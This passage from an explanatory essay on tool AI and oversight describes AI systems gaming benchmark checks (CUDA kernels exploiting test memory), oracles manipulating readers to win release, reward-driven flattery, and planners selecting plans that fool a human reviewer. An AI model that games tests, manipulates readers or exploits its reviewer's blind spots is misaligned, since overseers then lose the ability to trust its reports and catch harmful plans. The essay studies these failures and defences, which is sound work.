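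Later in 2025, the Sakana team examined the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange et al., 2025). The paper shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and it offers a stricter benchmark. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarizes the findings, reporting that some kernels had fixed answers for particular inputs and others relied on assumptions about the data. It identifies the missing check as a test on input sizes that the search had never seen.

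Nobody seems to have counted the bad kernels among the roughly 30,000 in Sakana's archive. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how another team screened them out to make a fair comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the team reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If that kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, the team rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. This is slow, but it lets the user find valid kernels ranked below an invalid one.

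Sakana's search ran every candidate to measure its speed, whereas Karnofsky's loop only predicts results. The memory exploit was possible because a running program can interfere with its own test, which a written plan for a hospital can't do. A planning tool that tests its candidates in live software has already started to act, even if it returns only a file.

### Proteins that existed only on the computer

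AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, but designers can use it in reverse. They start with a random sequence, change it a little at a time, and favor changes that raise AlphaFold's confidence score for the protein folding into a well-defined structure.

Wicky and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, tested 150 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. All scored above 0.7 on two of AlphaFold's confidence measures, which run from 0 to 1. The team put the genes for these designs into *E. coli* bacteria, and almost none produced a useful amount of dissolved protein. A few dissolved slightly, but none of those had both the expected size and structure.

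The team suspected that the search had found physically unrealistic sequences that AlphaFold still scored with high confidence. This would be extremal Goodhart, since AlphaFold was trained on natural proteins and the search had moved far away from them. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) later made this explanation more plausible. The researchers changed up to 40% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, sometimes in ways that should make the protein fall apart, and the newer AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same shapes. If a score barely changes in response to such damage, optimizing it won't steer a search away from damaged sequences.

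Designs also fail for reasons that predicting one chain's shape doesn't cover. According to *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, most of the unsuccessful designs in its collection failed because they weren't monomeric, meaning the molecules didn't stay single as intended.

*Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* reports a similar failure with one family of coiled proteins. AlphaFold was very confident about the designs, but they failed in the laboratory. The search had often finished in as few as five rounds, much faster than for two related families. The researchers first took this speed as a good sign, but later thought the search might have been collapsing onto shapes that can't exist.

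Wicky and colleagues kept the overall shapes from their failed designs but threw away the sequences. They used another program, ProteinMPNN, to write 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and used AlphaFold only to check them. A few dozen checks give much less opportunity to exploit AlphaFold's errors than the hundreds of steps in the original search. Other designers use the same approach, and *AlphaDesign* calls this rewriting "a crucial ingredient for successful protein design with AlphaFold". In the terms of the previous section, the designers went back to something like a base distribution of natural sequences and searched it less intensively.

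### Answers that held up

The same tools have also returned many answers that survived checking. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but hadn't found such an arrangement in many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve some advice about the likely symmetry, and after a few days it found one. The score for this problem has no gap because it tests the whole requirement directly. An ordinary computer can check all 227,920 sets of three points almost immediately.

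Sometimes the team had to close a gap by hand. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The computer's coordinates are rounded, so the spheres might overlap by a tiny amount. The mathematicians accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ only because they could prove that any arrangement that close to valid can be adjusted so that no spheres overlap.

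Problem 728 also ended well, with AI proving the intended statement once people had decided what it was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto first used AI to settle one version, when it was still unclear whether Erdős had meant it. Visitors to the website's forum then worked out which version they regarded as the real problem. On January 5, 2026, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover that version, and this led to a proof that Aristotle wrote in Lean. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that people generally recognized as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature.

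In protein design, *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery* describes using ProteinMPNN to redesign parts of three proteins from the malaria parasite, under constraints that protected the sites where drugs attach. The new versions were more stable in the laboratory and kept those sites. But AlphaFold had given every redesign a high confidence score, including the ones that later performed poorly, so the score didn't help in choosing between them.

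### What the record can support

Aletheia's 50 misdirected proofs show that a system can meet a request and defeat its purpose without taking any action beyond writing text for people to read. The jagged functions and the failed proteins support the stronger claim that a search can drive an answer into a region where the score no longer means anything. None of these results measures how often a planning tool would return such an answer to a hospital.

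These cases did very little harm beyond wasting researchers' time and embarrassing Sakana, partly because a worthless function affects nobody and a protein that bacteria can't make is merely useless. The kernels were the most dangerous, because a company could have installed one and got wrong results from its own software for months.

The other reason is that somebody had a second test that didn't share the first one's flaw. Georgiev's team had a proven limit to check against, Bloom knew what the original paper had asked, main_horse could run the kernels, and the protein designers could test their designs in bacteria. The hospital's managers have their own staff, who may or may not spot the problem on paper. If the staff miss it, the next test is a year of results.

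We therefore hear about the cases that had a good second test, so the published record is a biased sample. It leaves out every gap that nobody has noticed. It probably also contains too few small errors, since a false claim that a kernel is 20% faster may not attract the attention that a false claim of a 100-fold speedup does. The record is also biased in the other direction, because people write about searches that went absurdly wrong and hardly ever about ordinary requests that got useful answers.

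Studies that count every attempt avoid some of this. Feng and colleagues reported on all 700 problems partly because Tao had advised them to be open about the failures. Across thousands of runs, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the scores that coding agents work toward with their results on a separate set of real tasks. But even a well-measured rate is little help in predicting the rate on a different task. Aletheia's rate depended on how hard the intended problems were, and the protein designers reduced their rate by changing how they used the same predictor.

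Several of these answers also came too easily. The solution to problem 124 was very short, as were the disproofs from Meta's system, and the search for coiled proteins finished in a few rounds. An easy answer can still be right. The 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered properly were mostly easy as well, or somebody had already solved them, and they had stayed on the list because so few people had looked at them. But if a tool reports that the hospital can halve its average wait without giving anything up, the managers should check whether the question left something out before they accept the answer.

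## Choosing the form of the answer: plan, ranked list, summary or prediction

How easily the managers can check for a gap depends on what they asked the tool to return. It could return its best plan, a ranked list of plans, a summary of each plan, or only a prediction of what would happen if the hospital carried out somebody else's plan. A single plan is the hardest to check, because the managers have nothing to compare it with.

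### Ranked lists

Karnofsky wanted tools to display other high-scoring options next to the best one. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. If the tool listed two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, the user could pick the second, whereas an agent would carry out the first.

Armstrong expects a much longer list. It would start with plans to kill everyone, first with engineered plagues, then with nuclear weapons, then with nanobots and other methods, followed by ways of lobotomizing everyone. The good plans might not appear on the list.

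The hospital's list could look like this because many details of a plan hardly affect its score. Suppose closing the waiting list involves ten such details, like the start date and the wording of the letter to doctors, with two options for each. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the plan, and they all cost less than hiring a surgeon. A list of the top 1,000 plans might therefore contain only versions of this one.

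Armstrong still considers such a ranked list very worthwhile. The user can see from it that the tool has misinterpreted the request, and after a few corrections a good plan may appear near the top. The managers would need to read only the first line to see what had gone wrong. They could also ask for one plan of each kind, but then the tool would need a rule for what counts as a different kind. That rule might count closing the list and starting a second list for people waiting to join the first as different kinds of plan, even though they are equally bad.

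### Summaries

Armstrong's imaginary list is easy to judge because each entry plainly describes the result. He points out that the most efficient plan would instead be a long series of small steps, such as implementing an algorithm, funding a particular laboratory and sending an email to a politician. It might even be a sequence of commands to type.

At the hospital, the top plan might consist of forty small administrative changes, such as closing the referral desk an hour earlier, making doctors fill in a second form, and sending incomplete forms back by post. Each change would be routine, but together they could stop almost anyone from joining the list. The managers would have to work out the combined effect themselves or rely on the tool's summary. Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarize is "nearly the entirety of the problem".

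People can't solve this problem by asking for several summaries of a plan and choosing the best one, because without knowing what the plan does they can't tell which summary is accurate. Armstrong considers training the tool on simple plans that people understand, but he sees no guarantee that it would then summarize complicated ones accurately. His best suggestion is spot checks, which he regards as weak protection.

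Spot checks should work better for a hospital's plans than for the plans Armstrong had in mind, which would change the whole future of humanity. The hospital's managers can give the tool a plan from three years ago and see whether its summary includes the effects that turned out to matter. They can't test it this way on a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

### Three ways to score a report

Suppose a program writes many possible reports on a plan and returns the one with the highest score. It needs a rule for scoring them, and the people who argued about tools in 2012 discussed three:

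- the goodness of the outcome once the user has read the report
- the accuracy of the user's beliefs about what will happen
- the user's approval of the report

The first rule rewards false reports whenever they lead to better outcomes. If "better" means a shorter average wait at a lower cost, a report on "referral management" scores higher than an honest one, because the managers are more likely to approve the plan. They then cannot discover that their definition of a good outcome was wrong.

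A program can satisfy the second rule without being honest, by changing the world to make a belief accurate. Viliam Bur, a commenter in the debate, gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program reports that he will not get rid of it, that he will soon die whatever he does, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. He despairs and kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and his belief that he would die soon was accurate, but only because he read the report.

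The third rule rewards flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites the tendency of current language models to agree with their users, which can encourage vulnerable people in dangerous beliefs or plans. Armstrong gives a more extreme case, a rule that favors a summary if people in the future would agree that it was good. Under that rule, a plan to take over the world and rewire human minds so that they agree would score very well.

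Another participant replied to Bur that a tool would normally keep the search for an answer separate from its presentation, so someone would have to deliberately program the failure he described. The reply is a fair defense of Karnofsky's loop, which searches over plans and then just prints the best one. The defense is weaker for language models, because developers train them on people's ratings of whole answers, including the wording. The third rule has therefore already influenced how these models write.

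The managers can limit this influence by requiring a fixed set of figures for every plan, including the cost, the number of operations and the number of people turned away. They may still forget to include something important. Armstrong's examples are human autonomy and the value of dealing with genuine equals.

Armstrong also argued that if the search accounts for whether people will keep following a plan, it will favor plans that seduce them. A commenter replied that the same pressure could make plans more reasonable, since nobody would accept a plan to kill everyone.

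### Oracles that gain nothing by influencing people

All three rules score a report by what happens after somebody reads it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracles that have no reason to manipulate their readers. It assumes a worst case in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward.

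They call the first design a counterfactual oracle. The hospital could use it like this:

1. The managers ask for a number that a computer can measure later, such as the average wait next June. Call it F.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, with a probability of, say, 1%.
4. If the draw doesn't erase it, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the managers read the answer.
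5. If the draw does erase it, nobody ever reads it. The computer waits until June, measures F and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)², so that larger errors cost more.

The oracle's reward is I × −(F − o)², where I is 1 if its answer, o, is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when o is the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The answer can't affect F in those cases. An answer that somebody reads can affect F, but the oracle's reward is then zero, even if the answer persuades somebody to release the oracle.

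Armstrong and O'Rourke tested how this differs from ordinary prediction by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers reacted to any prediction they saw, which changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If they saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody saw, but not for the ones people saw.

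An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be exactly right, but only because publishing it had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle avoids this but is somewhat less accurate. That could be an advantage for the hospital, because its managers need a warning that ignores how they will react to it.

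The oracle can answer at any length, and several questions can share one draw. But the computer must be able to measure every answer, and nobody may tamper with the measurement. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, if the managers ask what would happen after opening another operating theater, they must be prepared to open one without seeing the forecast.

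They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove.

The second design, a low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the simplest version it can answer only yes or no. People read its answer and act on it, and then reward it for how well things turned out. For example, if it picks one of several stocks, its reward could be

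(number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The reward must depend only on the current question, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together.

This oracle can help with questions that have no measurable answer. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did, judged however they like. The hospital could do something similar with ten plans from its own staff, by trying the oracle's choice in one department and a randomly picked plan in another.

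An oracle limited to a list of ten plans can't suggest an eleventh. It is also a poor choice for questions where naming an answer could make it true, as when investors buy the stock it names and this raises its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent.

Asking many questions weakens the protection. Ten yes-or-no answers can encode any of 1,024 messages, one of which might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question.

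Both designs address the risk that an AI will manipulate people to get what it wants, but neither corrects a bad question. If the managers reward the oracle for a short average wait, and one of the ten plans is to close the waiting list, the oracle will pick that plan.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would rather build an AI with no goals. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

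The system gives more weight to short theories that fit the data well. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. The system then uses these weights to average the predictions of all the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the estimate of harm reflects both.

Several features are meant to stop the AI from developing goals. Its developers train it on fixed data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. It keeps no memory between questions. It also distinguishes "someone wrote that the wait fell" from "the wait fell", so that it learns to predict facts instead of imitating people. Users can ask it what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, which is close to the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

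One proposed use of a Scientist AI is to check another system's plan against every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and reject the plan if it is too likely to break the rule under any of them. Suppose the hospital has a rule against making patients wait longer for surgery, with a 70% chance that "patients" means people on the waiting list and a 30% chance that it means everyone who needs surgery. A program that considered only the more likely meaning would let the hospital close the list. A Scientist AI would reject that plan because it is too likely to break the rule under the other meaning. The check wouldn't help with a requirement that nobody had thought of and that no interpretation of the rule covered.

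In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

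Those numbers are mine. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause the kinds of harm they consider, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. The proof doesn't establish how small either is. They also specify what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

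In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven ordinary language models, not trained as Scientist AIs, for one property that a Scientist AI would need. A model's direct estimate of a probability should match the one you get by asking it about each possible cause and combining the answers. For example, a model might estimate a 60% chance that the hospital's surgeons will agree to work weekends, a 70% chance of reaching the target if they do, and a 10% chance if they don't. Combining these gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%, so a direct estimate of 65% would be inconsistent with the model's other answers.

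The two methods differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had much larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models did very well when the question was a calculation with every number supplied. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claims had several connected parts. Such questions are closer to what a hospital would ask.

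Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates missed the true probability by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points near 50%. But in every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so the managers could use this test to find predictions they shouldn't trust without knowing the right answer.

### Predictions for 10,000 plans

Suppose the managers have a perfectly honest oracle that only makes predictions. They could use it as follows:

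1. Ask a language model to write 10,000 plans.
2. Ask the oracle what each plan would cost and what the average wait on the list would be.
3. Keep the cheapest plan that meets the target.

These are lines 2 to 5 of Karnofsky's loop, with the managers doing the comparison themselves. The oracle correctly predicts that closing the list will meet the target at no cost, and the managers choose that plan. None of the oracle's answers is extreme or misleading, and it never recommends anything. The managers arrive at an extreme plan because they compare 10,000 answers to a question that doesn't ask how each plan would affect people.

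Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking a Scientist AI for plans could bring back the risks of an agent, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward. Like Tallinn, they also saw that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Their 2026 argument covers only the predictor, not the safety of agents that people build on top of it.

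They propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar role for the predictor, which might forecast the consequences of an agent's proposal to install a software patch. But somebody has to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues admit there that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They don't think theirs has to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. However, if the managers run 10,000 plans past the guardrail and take the cheapest one that passes, they are also searching for gaps in that definition.

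A counterfactual oracle would make the search awkward. If the managers asked about the 10,000 plans one at a time, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, they should expect about 100 erasures. After each one, they would have to carry out a plan without seeing its forecast. They could instead use a single draw for all the questions, which would leave a 1% chance of an erasure after which they would have to carry out a plan chosen at random, and that plan might be to close the list.

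### What the managers gain from asking for predictions

Even so, the managers are better off than if they had asked for the best plan, because they decide which plans to compare. They could choose ten values for each of four quantities: weekend sessions, extra surgeons, transfers to other hospitals and operating theater hours. That makes 10,000 combinations, none of which stops new patients from joining the waiting list. The top-ranked plan may well use the highest or lowest value of some quantity, but only within the range the managers chose.

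They also decide how many plans to try. If one plan in 50 restricts who can join the list, as guessed earlier, the chance that at least one of 20 plans does so is only about 33%. They can also read all 20 plans, which nobody would do with 10,000, and cross out the bad ones before asking for any predictions.

An ideal Scientist AI would also offer some protection against disappointment. Its estimates already allow for uncertainty, much like the shrunken scores described earlier, so the winning plan should on average do as well as the AI predicted. Current models fall short of this ideal, and Potash's results suggest that asking again in different words won't always correct an overestimate.

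The most useful advantage is that the managers can ask about effects the comparison left out, although they still have to think of the question. Once they have a few favorite plans, they can ask how many people will need surgery next year and not get it under each one. An honest oracle will answer "about 6,000" for the plan to close the list, because it gains nothing if they choose that plan.

They might prefer a question that covers everything, such as whether they will be glad in a year that they chose a plan. The question is sensible for a single plan. But if they ask it about 10,000 plans and take the one with the highest probability of a yes, they are using the approval rule again, and the plan they choose may have victims they never hear about.

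## Reviewing the plan: what a person can and cannot catch

The managers don't have to carry out a plan just because the tool returned it. If the tool recommends closing the waiting list, they will see what is wrong within a minute and ask for something else. The bad plan does no harm beyond the lost minute, because nobody carries it out.

Having a person review the plan is the most natural reply to the worry about extreme plans, and it is a good one. Rejecting a bad plan is far easier than writing a good objective, because people only have to recognize something they dislike, rather than list in advance everything they care about. Dantzig never thought of limiting vinegar, but his wife needed no explanation to see that 500 gallons of it was wrong. The reply gets stronger as plans get more extreme, since an absurd plan is easier to spot than a slightly bad one. Managers also have plenty of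 practice, because they read proposals from staff, consultants and software companies and turn down most of the bad ones.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raised two doubts about this reply: the reader may not recognize the bad plans, and she may have to read a great many plans before she reaches a good one. A short calculation shows how much each doubt matters.

### How much a reviewer changes

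A reviewer might reject 90% of the harmful plans she reads and 20% of the good ones. If 10% of the tool's plans are harmful, then out of 1,000 plans she approves 10 of the 100 harmful ones and 720 of the 900 good ones. So 10 of the 730 approved plans, or 1.4%, are harmful.

Now suppose that 900 of the tool's 1,000 plans are harmful. The same reviewer, whose judgment is as good as before, approves 90 of the harmful plans and 80 of the 100 good ones, so 53% of the plans she approves are harmful.

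In general, let p be the share of harmful plans before review, c the share of harmful plans she rejects (her catch rate) and f the share of good plans she rejects. Then

harmful share of approved plans = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The formula is easier to follow in odds. Review multiplies the odds that a plan is harmful by (1 − c)/(1 − f). For this reviewer, that is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 72, and odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 8.

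| Harmful before review | Harmful among approved plans | Plans read per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 53% | 5.9 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 9.9 |

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone choosing between these designs should understand exactly what people gain by routing plans through a human. He added that he had thought about this a good deal but hadn't made much progress in stating it precisely. For this particular reviewer, a rough answer is that review divides the odds of a bad plan by eight. The gain is large if most plans are fine to begin with and small if hardly any are.

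Asking for another plan after each rejection doesn't change these shares. If every new plan comes from the same search, the one the managers finally approve is a random draw from all the plans they would approve. When 90% of the plans the search produces are harmful, the approved plan is harmful 53% of the time, no matter how many the managers rejected first.

The earlier formula for the harm from a tool, (1 − c) × h, therefore holds only if the managers give up after a rejection. In the 90% case, they would then carry out a harmful plan 9% of the time and do nothing 83% of the time. But managers who need a plan will keep asking until they approve one, which raises the risk of carrying out a harmful plan to 53%. An agent would carry out a harmful plan 90% of the time, so the tool is still safer, though by much less than a catch rate of 90% suggests.

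Resubmitting a harmful plan raises the chance that a reviewer will approve it. If a tired reviewer has a 10% chance of approving the plan each time she sees it, the chance that she approves it at least once in seven independent readings is 52%.

If 90% of the plans are harmful, a reviewer who rejects a fifth of the good ones would need to catch more than 99.9% of the harmful ones to bring the harmful share of approved plans down to 1%. Review therefore works well when the search mostly returns acceptable plans. That is likely when a language model writes a few human-like plans for shortening a waiting list. Wentworth thinks that nearly every plan that would achieve a very ambitious goal is harmful, in which case the reviewer would have to be almost perfect.

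### What a reader can see in a plan

A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of defect a person misses, and the same person may catch nearly every defect of one kind and almost none of another.

Some defects are visible in the text of the plan. For example, anyone who reads "stop adding patients to the list" knows what it means. The main danger is that nobody reads that line, perhaps because it is 40 pages into the plan.

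Other defects are visible only to a specialist. In the plan made of forty small administrative changes, a finance director may see nothing odd about sending incomplete referral forms back by post, while a clerk at the referral desk knows that many of them never return. In 2012, Yudkowsky gave two harder cases. In the first, the chess computer Deep Blue tells you that you will lose unless you move a pawn. If you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. In the second, a planning oracle gives you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people can't verify that the protein will fold as the oracle predicts.

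Specialists now have programs like AlphaFold for that question, and they can also make the protein and examine it. Better tools let them see defects they couldn't see before. But experts can miss a mistake even when the whole argument is on the page. Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

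There are also defects that even a specialist will miss unless somebody asks the right question. Wentworth describes one in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). He imagines asking a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works as intended. He shares it online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power.

The user never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk. Other people eventually worked it out, and then anyone could build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

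Nothing in the design is false or hidden, and the generator is a reasonable answer to the question. He asked for something cheap and simple, and the same qualities make the bomb easy to build. Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either, if bombs never came up in it. Wentworth made this point in the title of a later post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022).

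In the hospital example, the plan is to do the quickest operations first. Every manager can understand this plan, but they will find out that hip patients wait longer only if one of them asks who would be worse off.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. That is usually acceptable for a saw because the danger is obvious. But people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, and the dangers of those problems are likely to be less obvious.

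He would rather have designers deal with the danger in advance, as they do with saws that stop when the blade touches skin. In the comments he tells a story about a bomber, possibly the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. A little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever fixed the problem. A designer has to solve such a problem only once, but a user who has to remember a vital question could forget it on any use. If a user forgets on average once in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 uses is 63%.

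One commenter replied that people learn from accidents and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. The total risk can stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough. For example, a risk of 1% in the first year that halves every year never adds up to more than 2%. This is a good answer for table saws and waiting lists but a poor one for the fusion generator, because nobody can take back a published design after the first accident.

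Another commenter thought the story was really about dangerous technology in too many hands, and that it could happen even with an AI that shared our values. That may be true, but the person who decided to publish the design still missed the danger.

A third considered whether a model that only imitates human writers would be safer. Suppose 99% of the people who invent such a generator realize that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% don't notice and publish. A model that predicts published articles will then imitate the 1%. Its training data doesn't show the other inventors' caution, so a human-like plan can lack a warning that most humans would have acted on.

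### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is much more optimistic about review. He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that she could never have had. A buyer can run programs on a new graphics chip without knowing how to make one. If that is generally true, people can safely delegate difficult work to AI, including much of the research on making AI safe.

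Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution takes many attempts but checking it is trivial. It also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to program, though people can quickly check that it works. The second example is less convincing, because a visitor can check that her photos load but can't tell by looking whether strangers can read her messages.

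Wentworth's objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) is mostly about faults of that sort. He claims that if he researched one of his belongings in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find that it was bad in some way that clearly made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. He didn't know what to look for when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no incentive to do better. He expects people who delegate research to AI to get similarly flawed research.

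Another of his examples is a company with 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product. The product fails if any part is wrong, and the company can't afford to test it repeatedly. When it fails, the worker who made the yellow connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly. The hospital could be in the same position a year after it adopts the forty administrative changes. There might be far fewer patients on the list, but the hospital wouldn't know which change was responsible, or whether fewer people had become ill.

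Critics in the comments had two main replies. One person said that when he learns more about a popular product, he mostly discovers clever ideas he hadn't noticed. Others pointed out that Christiano is comparing two tasks, and that a refrigerator with a hidden fault is still much easier to inspect than to build. This is correct, but it doesn't help the managers much, because they need to catch the bad plans and can still miss them even if reviewing a plan is easier than writing one.

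Wentworth has also given a mathematical counterexample to the general claim. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops. Christiano answers that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can reject any program she is unsure about and ask for one that obviously stops.

Rejecting every plan the reviewer doesn't fully understand is a very useful policy, but it also rejects good plans. Suppose a reviewer who follows it catches 99.9% of the harmful plans and rejects 95% of the good ones. Her review divides the odds that a plan is harmful by 50, instead of by 8 as in the earlier example. If 90% of the plans she receives are harmful, 15% of those she approves are harmful, compared with 53% in the earlier example. But she approves only about one plan in 170.

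She can be this strict only if some plans are both good and easy to understand. The hospital has several, such as weekend operations. For a task like Yudkowsky's self-replicating nanomachines, there may be none, in which case a strict reviewer would never approve anything.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how good a check has to be. Wentworth says reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano responds that nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result, as with fraud.

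Whether a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough depends on what happens when the check fails. In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), Yudkowsky considers cases where people don't get another try. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he discusses would be impossible to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually works. He objects that the first critical attempt has to succeed.

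Christiano is right about tasks where a mistake is tolerable and the reviewer can either say what a good answer must do and test for it, or insist on an answer she understands. Examples include Sudoku, formal proofs, most software and most plans for a single hospital department. Wentworth is right about tasks where most of the work is figuring out what to ask, such as choosing a refrigerator that will suit you for fifteen years or finding a new way to organize surgery. Yudkowsky is right about plans that no human could understand and nobody can test safely.

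One plan can involve all of these. The managers can easily check that a schedule never puts two patients in one operating theater at the same time, but checking that nobody will regret the schedule is much harder.

### Plans selected for the reviewer's approval

So far the reviewer has read plans that the tool chose without regard to what she would notice. If the tool instead selects plans that she will rate highly, her catch rate can fall sharply.

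Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, illustrates this with the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about those things, or one who cares only about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behavior. The two children act alike at first, but then the one who cares only about her verdict notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves him. The child spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger mistakes in her judgment. Eventually, he may find a meaningless string of symbols that he could write on a blackboard to get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

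Turner argues that a system built to find highly rated plans is also searching for mistakes in the rating. He thinks a superintelligent planner that can choose from an enormous range of real-world plans will find ways to fool the person judging them, even when the goal is only to make diamonds or plant flowers. For the same reason, he doubts the common hope that a plan is always easier to judge than to write. It may not be if the writer knows how you judge and is working to get your approval.

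In a simple model of how this affects the reviewer with a 90% catch rate, she rates each plan and approves those above 51.6. Good plans have normally distributed ratings with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so she rejects 20% of them. Harmful plans' ratings are also normally distributed, with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 20, so she rejects 90% of them. Their ratings vary more because some are absurd, while others look excellent because they hide drawbacks that an honest plan would have to include. Before review, only 10% of the plans are harmful.

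| The tool submits only plans that she would rate above | Share that are harmful | How rare such plans are |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 |
| 90 | 5% | 1 in 780 |
| 100 | 27% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 110 | 84% | 1 in 630,000 |

The reviewer's approval is strong evidence that a plan is safe when the tool writes only a few plans. If it searches through hundreds of thousands for the one she will like best, the plan it selects is probably harmful, even though she reviews it just as carefully.

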